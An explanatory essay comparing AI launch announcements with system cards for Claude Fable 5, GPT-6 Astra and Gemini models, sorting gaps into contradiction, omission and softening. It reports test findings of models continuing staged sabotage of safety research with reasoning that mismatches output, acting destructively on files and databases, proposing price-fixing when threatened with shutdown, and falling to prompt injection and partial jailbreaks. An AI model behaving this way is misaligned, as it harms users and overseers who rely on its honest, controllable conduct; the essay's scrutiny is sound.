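# Whether disclosure in technical documents excuses reassuring announcements about AI models

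## What do AI companies say about a model's risks, and in which documents?

When AI companies release a new model, they describe it in several documents written for different readers. The launch post, a web announcement of a few pages, is for customers, the press and the general public. The system card, which some companies call a model card, is a technical report with detailed findings on the model's capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and known faults. It can run to hundreds of pages, and companies often use it to report tests that went badly and judgments they found hard to make. A launch post could therefore be reassuring while a worrying finding appears on page 150 of the system card, which raises the question of whether the company has told the public about that finding.

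Defenders of the practice argue that a company has disclosed a finding once it publishes it in full, for free, and links to it from the announcement, because a short post can't include everything. Critics reply that the company knows most people will read only the announcement, and that details published elsewhere won't correct a false belief the announcement gave those readers.

### From the press briefing down to the appendices

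The most visible statements are those executives make, including their posts on social media. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the September 2026 press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A remark like this can go further than the company's position. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal opinion. The public got two versions of who had said what even on launch day, because Franzen's headline quoted the slogan while Horne's attributed the view to one of the founders.

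The launch post comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by introducing "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model is one that acts as its makers and users intend. Anthropic's June 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 began by describing a model "that we've made safe for general use". The headline message is what a person learns from reading only sentences like these, the title and anything the executives add.

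Beyond that, launch posts vary in how much safety information they include. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, places its safety and alignment section second to last, just before pricing. Anthropic devoted a large part of its Fable 5 post to safeguards and wrote there that models of this class "present significant risks", but it covered the model's own misbehavior in a single paragraph that ends by referring readers to the system card. Anthropic refers readers to the card more explicitly on the product page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, where it writes that the accompanying card "covers safety results in depth".

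Some companies have lately published a short safety document in addition to the launch post and the card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven points in under a thousand words. Most of them describe improvements, but in the fifth OpenAI reports that it was harder than before to catch the model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Google's counterpart is a separate safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, signed by Dragan and Popa (2026). Such documents weaken the claim that a company must choose between a slogan and a 300-page report.

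Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 covers both Fable 5, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small number of vetted partners. The card has a two-page executive summary, about 300 pages of main text, and an eleven-page appendix that contains mostly the model's answers in interviews about its own welfare. By character count, the card is nearly thirty times as long as the launch post.

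A card can also change after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a log of edits at the top. Within four weeks, OpenAI had added two appendices covering two more models and an agent product. Six days after launch, it revised the alignment chapter, adding the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Most reporters on deadline would have read the card on launch day, before OpenAI added that sentence.

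One finding about Claude Fable 5 illustrates how the detail builds up on the way down:

- In the launch post, Anthropic explained that it had widened its filter on biology questions because it was "no longer certain" that the old, narrow one was enough.
- On page 3 of the card, in the executive summary, the company judged that the model falls short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological and chemical weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".
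- On page 18 it gave its overall verdict on that danger: "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".
- On pages 22 and 23 it described the test that gave the strongest single signal. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

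These passages don't contradict one another, and the launch post does mention the danger. But readers who stop at the launch post learn that Anthropic took a precaution, not that the threshold was a close call, which is disclosed only on page 3.

Anthropic referred readers to its next risk report, which it had not yet published, for a fuller discussion of the remaining risk. A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the risks from its models are. According to Anthropic, a risk report covers all of its models and their safeguards together and need not accompany every release, while a system card covers one new model and describes how that model changes the latest assessment. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis whenever a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed in public.

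Other companies divide the material differently, and the documents' names can be misleading. Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, so Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) serves the same purpose as a system card at other companies. A company that offers shares to the public must also issue a prospectus, which its lawyers draft for investors.

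Different people write these documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes engineers who care most about performance, safety teams who assess risk and communications teams who manage what outsiders hear, all typically working separately. This is a general account of the industry that does not draw on interviews or internal records, so it is weak evidence about any particular company. It is consistent with Anthropic's description of its own procedure for catastrophic risks, in which subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. As Anthropic describes it, the procedure does not cover the wording of the launch post.

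It is less clear whom the long document serves. Google DeepMind wrote its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for developers, hoping that more information would help them build responsibly on the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists a wider group of people who need to check a company's safety claims, including users, investors, insurers and policymakers, and adds that many of the details take expert judgment to interpret. The document also leaves a record. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who works through the cards of major models as they appear, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" and otherwise look just as one would expect. If so, part of the length is there to protect the company, and any information it gives an ordinary reader is incidental.

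### From a short label to hundreds of pages

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as one- or two-page records that would accompany a trained model and state what it was for, how well it worked and for whom it worked less well. Mamirov and colleagues still treat that proposal as the conceptual baseline. A reader could get through such a card in a few minutes and would have had little reason to ask whether anything was buried in it.

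The long form arrived with GPT-4 in March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card of some 60 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, had about 120. The Claude Fable 5 card of June 2026 has just under 320, and its chapter on alignment alone, at 119 pages, is as long as the whole Opus 4 card had been a year earlier. (Not all of the bulk concerns safety: 56 pages go to benchmark results.)

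OpenAI's recent cards are shorter but still long. In the PDF edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the most dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. The web edition, including its later appendices, has less than half as much text as Anthropic's card for Fable 5. In Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, the executive summary starts on page 5 and the assessment of misuse starts on page 21.

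Layout matters as well as length. OpenAI built a website with a linked table of contents for its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so a journalist can send readers straight to the chapter on a particular kind of deception. A short document can be harder to use than a long one if it leaves out the essentials. For example, the "Known Limitations" section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* only refers readers to the card of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

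The cards have grown longer at least partly because models can do more, which leaves more to test, and because companies now run evaluations that did not exist in 2023. These reasons can explain why Anthropic wrote 119 pages on alignment without assuming that it meant to hide something in them. The added length is also the reason outsiders know most of what they do about these models' faults. But it has widened the gap between what a company has published and what the public can be said to have heard.

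AI companies have no common format for documenting their models. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section titles. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader who knows where one company reports a model's problems therefore has little idea where to look in another company's card.

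### Published, misled, to blame

As an everyday example, an owner lets a holiday cottage through an online listing titled "Inspected this spring, safe for families". A link at the foot of the listing opens a 90-page house manual. On page 61, the owner has accurately copied the inspector's finding that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide into the back bedroom in an east wind.

The net impression of the listing is the overall message that a reasonable member of its audience takes from it, not the literal truth of each sentence. The owner might defend every word, since an inspector did come in the spring and the air is clean on most days, but a family that reads the listing will conclude that nothing in the house is likely to hurt them. The entry on page 61 is a buried disclosure, which is a true, published statement in a place where most of the people it concerns will not find or understand it.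 The owner also has a duty of candor toward the guests, which is a moral or legal duty not to leave an audience with a false belief about a risk it has reason to care about. Sensible people agree that the owner has this duty but disagree about whether page 61 fulfills it.

People who argue about such cases often confuse three questions that have different answers and need different evidence. The first is whether the owner published the fact, which anyone can check in the manual. The second is whether the guests came away with a false belief, which requires asking them what they understood. The third is who is to blame if they were misled. That depends on what the owner knew and intended, and on how much reading one can fairly expect of a family booking a weekend away.

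Companies sometimes release an AI model without publishing a document about its risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said on April 2, 2025 that the documents were forthcoming, but none had appeared a week later. This complaint is about missing documents, and it would stand even if Google had never made a reassuring remark about the model. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 differs because it concerns a safeguard that Anthropic described in the system card but left out of the launch post.

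Most measures of openness cover only what companies publish. Mamirov and colleagues had language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models against a checklist, and several leading companies reached about 80 percent. A fact on page 200 counts as much as one in the first paragraph, so the score is no evidence about what readers believe. It may also overstate how much companies disclose, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public documents rarely let an outsider tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. The defense that "it was all in the card" therefore depends on a claim that outsiders usually can't check.

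Blame is harder to assign than either of the other two, because several people can contribute to a false belief. A reporter may leave out the qualification in a careful post, or a customer may skim it. Within the company, a communications team that never read the alignment chapter has made a different mistake from an executive who read it and approved the headline anyway, but readers can't tell from the launch post which happened.

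## Where have reassuring announcements and technical documents differed?

A launch post always leaves out most of what is in the system card, so a missing finding proves little by itself. What matters is how the short text relates to the long one on a point readers would care about. There are four possibilities:

- **Contradiction:** the two texts can't both be true.
- **Omission:** the company leaves a finding out of the short text, and readers who knew of it would think differently about the subject.
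- **Softening:** the company touches on the subject but drops the number or condition that makes it worrying.
- **Adequate summary:** someone who reads only the short text comes away with roughly the right idea.

Whether an announcement softens a technical document or summarizes it adequately is a matter of judgment, and reasonable readers could reach the opposite verdict in some of the cases below.

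The release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 has examples of all four. It is also the best documented case, because Anthropic published a detailed post and a far more detailed card the same day, then changed the card within two days under public pressure.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic had limited an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organizations because of the model's hacking ability. It justified releasing Fable 5 to everyone by pointing to new classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse and stop the main model from answering. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" and listed classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude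 Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer instead. "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," the company wrote.

The system card contained a fourth safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the original passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). In it, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Fable 5 would answer, but less well. Anthropic named three ways to do this: changing the prompt, applying steering vectors (numerical changes to a model's internal activity that push its behavior in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent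 of organizations.

If an engineer at a rival company had asked Fable 5 to help build software for training a large model, the engineer would have received a deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5, with no notice. If the software then ran badly, the engineer could not have told whether the cause was the model's limits, the wording of the request or the safeguard. If the request had instead concerned a virus, the engineer would have seen a notice that Opus 4.8 had answered.

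The launch post's promise to inform users was literally true, because "this" referred to requests in the three areas Anthropic had just named. Its claim to discuss "each" new safeguard was false, because the card described a fourth, hidden safeguard and called it new. The post also referred readers to the card for the "wider suite of safeguards". Anthropic could cite this in its defense, but a reader would take the phrase to mean older, standing protections, and the card described the hidden safeguard in a section on novel ones.

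The remaining sentence is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Those sessions included the ones in which the hidden safeguard reduced the model's performance without switching models. By the company's estimate, these were rare enough that "effectively the same" was accurate on average, but it was wrong for the customers affected.

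The overall impression was that Anthropic tells users when it holds the model back. That impression was false, and readers could have formed it from the literally true sentence alone.

Critics were only partly right to call the passage buried. In the revised edition it is on page 13, in the introduction, so anyone reading the card from the beginning reaches it before any test results. But it is missing from the executive summary, where Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's extra safeguards block tasks in high-risk domains "such as biology and cybersecurity". That wording again allows for a further safeguard without suggesting that one exists.

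The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from people who rarely agree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". He reprinted the card's passage in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on Interconnects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of an Anthropic project, worried about the effect on people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

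A fuller launch post would have answered only some of these critics. Howard and Neyshabur objected to the restriction itself, which would have been just as strict even if Anthropic had announced it in the first paragraph. Ball and Lambert objected at least partly to the secrecy. The size of the outcry is therefore a poor measure of how badly the post misled people.

On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible and that "we made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account on X explaining the original choice. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so making one robust enough takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic had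 wanted to launch quickly, and it apologized for the result.

There is a real engineering argument for hiding the downgrades. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explained that each visible downgrade tells an attacker that the last attempt triggered the safeguard, so the company must make the safeguard much broader to compensate. Mowshowitz still thought the hidden version indefensible. If 0.03 percent of requests trigger a safeguard but a large share of organizations can't rule out that theirs did, the damage to trust extends far beyond the requests affected. On this view, the safeguard is material even though it affects a small share of traffic.

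The engineering argument is a reason to hide each occasion on which the safeguard acts, but not to leave the safeguard out of the launch post, since Anthropic had already published its existence, targets and methods in a document that any rival could download. The company has not explained why the post covered three areas when the card covered four. The evidence is consistent with haste, different people writing the two documents, or a wish to avoid this reaction.

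Anthropic's stated reasons also shifted a little. In the card, its main concern was that it might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that after the reversal, a spokesperson also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their own chips. The second reason is compatible with the first, but customers heard it only after they complained.

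On June 11 Anthropic revised the card. In the changelog at the front, it wrote that it had "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and rewritten section 1.5, deleted a footnote about models with the earlier version of the safeguards, and marked the passages in the model welfare chapter that still concern that version. It did not mention in the changelog that the earlier safeguard had been invisible. The original wording is easiest to find on the blogs that copied it.

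Anthropic never made the matching correction to the launch post. The post still lists three classifiers and contains a promise to discuss each new safeguard. Its only dated edit, from launch day, adds a credit to a biotechnology company. The omission matters less now that users see a notice when the fourth safeguard acts, but the launch post has a larger audience than the corrected document.

The post and the revised card also differed on a smaller point, which drew less attention. In the post, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 would automatically handle flagged requests, and called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". On page 14 of the card, it said that software developers who connect to the model through its programming interface, or API, get an outright refusal unless they arrange otherwise. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that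 outside evaluators, most of whom used the API, had to switch on the fallback to Opus 4.8 themselves or score the task as a failure. This is an inconvenience and not a danger, but a developer who relied on the post would have built software that wrongly assumed the fallback was automatic.

### Did Anthropic report regressions quietly?

A second criticism concerned how the model behaved in tests. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card includes safety regressions, meaning results worse than those of earlier models, but Anthropic reported them "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS regarded this as the clearest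 sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

Simula named three regressions: sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and conversations about self-harm. Readers can check each one in the card's detailed section, its executive summary and the launch post. Most of the tests used Mythos 5, but Fable 5 is the same underlying model.

Simula reported that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release. Anthropic printed the institute's findings on pages 129 to 131 of the card. When the institute gave Mythos 5 ordinary research work, the model committed no sabotage. In a second kind of test, the institute wrote the opening of a work session in which the model had supposedly already begun to sabotage the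 research, then let it continue. Mythos 5 actively carried on the sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Opus 4.8.

The arithmetic is right, since fourteen is seven times two, but Simula left out that the testers had started the sabotage themselves. It also described the result as the model working against attempts to test its own behavior, which the institute did not measure. The institute noted that a model may never meet such a situation in real use, but called the increase "noteworthy" because a model that slips into small misdeeds might then be more likely to persist. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the prepared session included reasoning, its reasoning did not match its visible output in 69 percent of cases. The figure was almost the same for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8.

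On the institute's test, the new model continued prepared misbehavior at fourteen times the rate of Opus 4.8. Anthropic described this result in less detail toward the front of the card. In a list of key findings on page 100, it softened the result, acknowledging that the model more readily continues such misbehavior but giving no figures and adding that it did not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". In the executive summary, it left the result out and described the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. It also left the result out of the launch post, where it wrote that misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", a statement explicitly about a different, automated assessment. How serious these omissions are depends on how much one thinks a test with a staged beginning can reveal.

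In a **prompt injection**, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read during a task, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey them. Anthropic reported four sets of tests. The figures below are for models using extended reasoning. The first row gives the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, and the other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded with the safeguards in place at launch.

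| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by the outside firm Gray Swan | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Browsing the web | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

In the executive summary, Anthropic called the results broadly comparable to those of the two earlier models, noted that the coding and computer-use scores fell between theirs, and singled out the Gray Swan result as the best yet seen. These statements are accurate, but the summary omitted browsing, the one test in which the new model did clearly worse than both. The Gray Swan benchmark is also the least informative of the four, since Anthropic noted in the body of the card that its models had scored at or near the top for several releases and that it was looking for a replacement.

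Opus 4.8 was already on general sale, and a customer who switched a browsing assistant from it to Fable 5 would, on the browsing test, have made the assistant thirteen times as easy to hijack. Yet on page 91 Anthropic called Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model". That is true for coding and for operating a computer, but false for browsing with the safeguards customers had. Without safeguards, and with extended reasoning on both models, Fable 5 did slightly better at browsing (29.7 percent against 31.5 for Opus 4.8). Anthropic fully disclosed the problem on page 97, where it also reported that new safeguards had cut the rate to zero in all 129 test scenarios and that it planned to deploy them. The launch post doesn't cover prompt injection.

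CAISS is on its firmest ground here. The summary consists of true statements, but Anthropic chose the good results and dropped the bad one.

The criticism is weakest on self-harm. In the executive summary, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in how Mythos 5 responds when users discuss suicide and self-harm. In the detailed section, it reported that Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54 percent of the time in simulated multi-turn conversations, compared with 70 percent for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are about 14 points either way, so the numbers alone don't establish a decline, but Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which clinicians dispute.

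Anthropic wrote in the summary that it had "largely dealt with" these issues by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model in its own app. With those instructions, Fable 5 scored 96 percent, better than Opus 4.8's 85. Fable 5 scored 58 percent through the API, where the instructions don't apply and companies building products on the model must write their own. Anthropic also conceded in the body of the card that the new instructions were less effective against one fault, endorsing self-harm as an effective way to cope. The summary is adequate for users of Anthropic's app but somewhat understates the problem for everyone else, and the launch post doesn't mention it.

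Simula's list could have included two more findings. One evaluation was built from past sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively, for example by deleting files or altering live databases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8 and with wider effects, though it stressed that the behavior was rare in absolute terms. The company Andon Labs tested Fable 5 itself by having it run a simulated vending business and warning it that all but the most profitable competitor would be shut down. Of the three models competing, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it did so despite calling this "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" in its reasoning. Andon Labs reported a partial regression from Opus 4.8.

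The executive summary candidly reports the reckless actions, along with evidence that the model registers them as transgressions while committing them. The launch post covers the whole subject with one word, "low", and a comparison with Opus 4.8 that both of these tests qualify. Readers of the post therefore got a softened version of what Anthropic had stated plainly in one sentence of the card.

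CAISS was right that good news appears earlier in the documents than bad news. Its claim that Anthropic disclosed the regressions quietly is weaker, because one of the three it cites is in the executive summary and Anthropic reported all three in the body with figures. Simula's own summary also left out a condition, which made the most alarming result sound worse than it was.

### "Safe" and "safe enough"

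In the launch post, Anthropic is most frank about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, because it lets someone use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but added that the UK institute "has made progress towards one" in a short period of testing. It also said that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

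A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left out the clause beginning with "although". The card gives more detail. Within hours, the institute's testers had got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack. They had not managed a complete attack reliably, and they were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. The post is an adequate summary because it tells readers that experts had begun to get past the safeguards, even though it leaves out that the attack already worked for single questions.

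The sentence just before it is weaker. Anthropic wrote in the post that a bug bounty, in which it pays outsiders to break the safeguards, had produced no universal jailbreak "in over 1,000 hours of testing". In the card, Anthropic explained that the figure was an estimate, "on the order of 1,000 hours", based on roughly 100,000 attempts in a public contest. The contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The post presented the estimate as a minimum and did not mention that it came from tests on a different model. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, all 2,000 attempts failed. Unlike real attackers, participants in the bounty could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after the system blocked them.

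Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, found a way to make the same stand-in, Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after spending five days adapting the method to the launch version. Anthropic wrote in the post that on complex and realistic tasks it had seen no successful jailbreaks "on our production system". That can be literally true if it excludes the Firefox result because Trajectory Labs attacked the stand-in. But Anthropic's reassuring figure of 1,000 hours also came from the stand-in, so it should not count for the production system either.

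The broadest difference is in the use of the word "safe". At the start of the post, Anthropic describes a model "that we've made safe for general use". In the chapter on hacking, it wrote that testing was essential to establish that the model was "safe enough to make generally available". It did not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a respectable standard for many purposes, since few attackers have such skills and Anthropic planned to detect and patch whatever they found. Still, a member of the public who reads "safe" is unlikely to picture a defense that Anthropic expects to last for days against top experts.

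On launch day, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Goldman that the company was "pushing the frontier in a safe manner" and that this was the main thing she wanted people to take away. On page 18 of the card, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It added that it did not think such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Penn's remark is consistent with this if "a safe manner" means with serious precautions, but it softens a judgment that Anthropic's specialists had hedged heavily.

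Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Penn had also said the company felt "more confident" with its guardrails in place, a narrower remark that holds up better. The card supports that comparison. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of a set of simple hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent, but only 5 percent with Fable 5. Executives speaking off the cuff can evidently be brief and accurate if they compare the model with its predecessors instead of vouching for it outright.

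### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has done this too, although the evidence about Anthropic's competitors is thinner. In the opening line of its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model, but it acknowledged in its safety overview that misbehavior had become harder to catch in the chain of thought. Both statements can be true, since a model can behave better than its rivals and still be harder to check. But researchers judge how aligned a model is partly by reading its reasoning, so the second statement is a reason to be less confident in the first. The opening line omitted this problem, but a reader could get an adequate summary of it from five minutes with the overview, without reading the full card.

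Anthropic reported in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card that the model's reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret than before, but did not mention this in the launch post. OpenAI's separate overview handled a similar finding better.

Simula reported that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had regressions "comparable" to Anthropic's, and called the problem industry-wide. Its article doesn't identify the regressions or compare them with OpenAI's announcement. The article is therefore some evidence that new models often get worse in places, but it can't tell us whether OpenAI's announcement hid the regressions.

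Google's announcements are harder to compare with its technical documents, which have sometimes been missing or incomplete. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and the section on known limitations in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card only refers readers to the previous model's card. Even a careful reader can't tell from that section whether a fault has been fixed, has persisted or has grown worse.

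Comparing announcements with technical documents is biased against companies that disclose more. Anthropic supplies most of the examples here largely because its card is detailed enough to reveal the gaps in its launch post. If a company never tests for prompt injection in browsers, or tests and doesn't publish the results, critics have no equivalent of page 97 to compare with its announcement. Simula also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about whether test questions had leaked into the training data. The number of entries per company in the table below therefore means very little.

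### How the cases sort

| Subject | Short text | Technical document | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: number of new safeguards | Post: three, described as "each" | Four | Contradiction |
| Fable 5: flagged API requests | Post: Opus 4.8 answers automatically | Refused by default | Contradiction |
| Fable 5: telling users about restrictions | Post: promised for three areas | Hidden in a fourth, until the reversal | Omission, behind a literally true sentence |
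| Mythos 5: continuing staged sabotage | Post and executive summary: nothing | 14%, against 2% for Mythos Preview | Omission |
| Mythos 5: prompt injection while browsing | Executive summary: best score on another test | 6.5%, against 0.5% for Opus 4.8 | Omission |
| Self-harm conversations | Post: nothing. Executive summary: "some regressions" | Worse through the API, better in the app | Omission in the post, mostly adequate in the summary |
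| Reckless actions | Post: misbehavior "low". Executive summary: describes them | More frequent than with Opus 4.8 | Softening in the post, adequate in the summary |
| Fable 5: bug bounty | Post: over 1,000 hours | An estimate, for a stand-in model | Softening |
| Fable 5: overall safety | Post and executive: "safe" | Expected to withstand experts for several days | Softening |
| Fable 5: novel biological weapons | Post: a wider filter, as a precaution | A much less clear judgment than before | Softening in the post, adequate in the summary |
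| Fable 5: universal jailbreak | Post: UK testers have made progress | Partial success within days | Adequate |
| GPT-6 Astra: reading its reasoning | Opening line: "most aligned". Overview: harder to monitor | A later caution about unobserved failures | Omission in the opening line, adequate in the overview |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: known limitations | None compared | Refers to an older card | Omission in the card itself |

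Both contradictions are about how the product works, and a careful colleague could have caught them by comparing the launch post with section 1.5. Almost every sentence in the post about the model's dangers is true if read literally, so a company that checked the post only for false statements would have changed little in it.

Some of the gaps probably come from carelessness, because they don't all flatter the company. For the first 16 days, the executive summary of the Fable 5 card rated the risk from the model's own misbehavior as "low", while the detailed chapter rated it "very low", so the summary was the more worrying of the two. Anthropic corrected the discrepancy on June 25 and recorded the change. When the company did raise its estimate, in the card for the later Fable 5.1, it said so directly. In two sentences of that card's summary, Anthropic wrote that it now rated the risk of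 catastrophic harm "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

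## Who reads each document, and do companies put bad news where fewer people look?

People probably read system cards less often than launch posts. If they read both equally often, reporting a finding only in the card would mislead almost nobody. Both sides of the argument tend to assume that people read the cards less, but direct evidence is scarce. AI companies don't appear to publish page views or downloads for their system cards, and no survey seems to have asked buyers whether they opened one before choosing a model.

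Indirect evidence from Hugging Face suggests that at least some developers look at model cards. *Systematic Analysis of 32K AI Model Cards* (2024) covers 32,111 cards there. When the researchers added detailed cards to popular models that had little or no documentation, downloads rose moderately. But most of these cards are brief. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a median of 451 words for models with many downloads, or about two minutes of reading. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards from AI companies and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Developers who read a two-minute card may not read a document nearly 70 times as long.

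For comparison, Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, estimated that reading the privacy policies and terms of service would take two hours or more for 34 of 70 digital services. At Obar's assumed speed of roughly 200 words a minute, an average system card takes about two and a half hours to read. A 300-page card with 300 words to a page would take seven and a half hours.

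Professionals don't necessarily read such documents closely either. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 22 papers with empirical findings on how people write and use AI documentation. Many practitioners glance at a document and then ask colleagues for the details. That works inside a company, but a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't call the team that wrote the document. In one of the studies, a significant share of non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks misidentified the model's basic purpose.

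### Licenses, terms of service and annual reports

The best measurements of whether people read long disclosures come from other fields. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used browsing records from 45,091 American households in January 2007 to study visits to 66 software companies that posted their license agreements online but didn't make buyers click through them. In 120,545 visits to companies that charged for their software, people opened a license 55 times (0.05 percent). Even among the 3,534 people who began to pay, only six (0.17 percent) opened a license during the month. People who opened a license spent a median of 29 seconds on a text that takes eight to ten minutes to read. The published version (2014) covers 90 companies and gives much the same rate, one or two shoppers in every 1,000.

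A system card contains more that would interest a buyer than a software license does. The typical product in the study cost $64, while a company about to build its business on a model has far more at stake and can assign an employee to read the card. The reading rate among such buyers is surely well above 0.2 percent. Among people who use a free chatbot, it could be lower than that, since a license, unlike a system card, is a contract that binds the user. Bakos and colleagues also found that shoppers opened small companies' licenses more often than large companies', perhaps because they trusted familiar names. If so, ordinary customers may scrutinize the best-known AI companies less than obscure competitors.

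Some economists have argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect everyone else, so low readership needn't matter. A seller that can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer both the same terms, and bad terms will drive the readers away. To calculate how large the minority must be, Bakos and colleagues assumed that better terms cost the seller 20 percent of the price on every sale, based on what software companies charge for support, and that every reader who finds bad terms refuses to buy. Under those assumptions, the seller profits from offering good terms only if at least 20 percent of buyers read them, because otherwise losing the readers is cheaper. The actual share of readers was about 200 times smaller than that.

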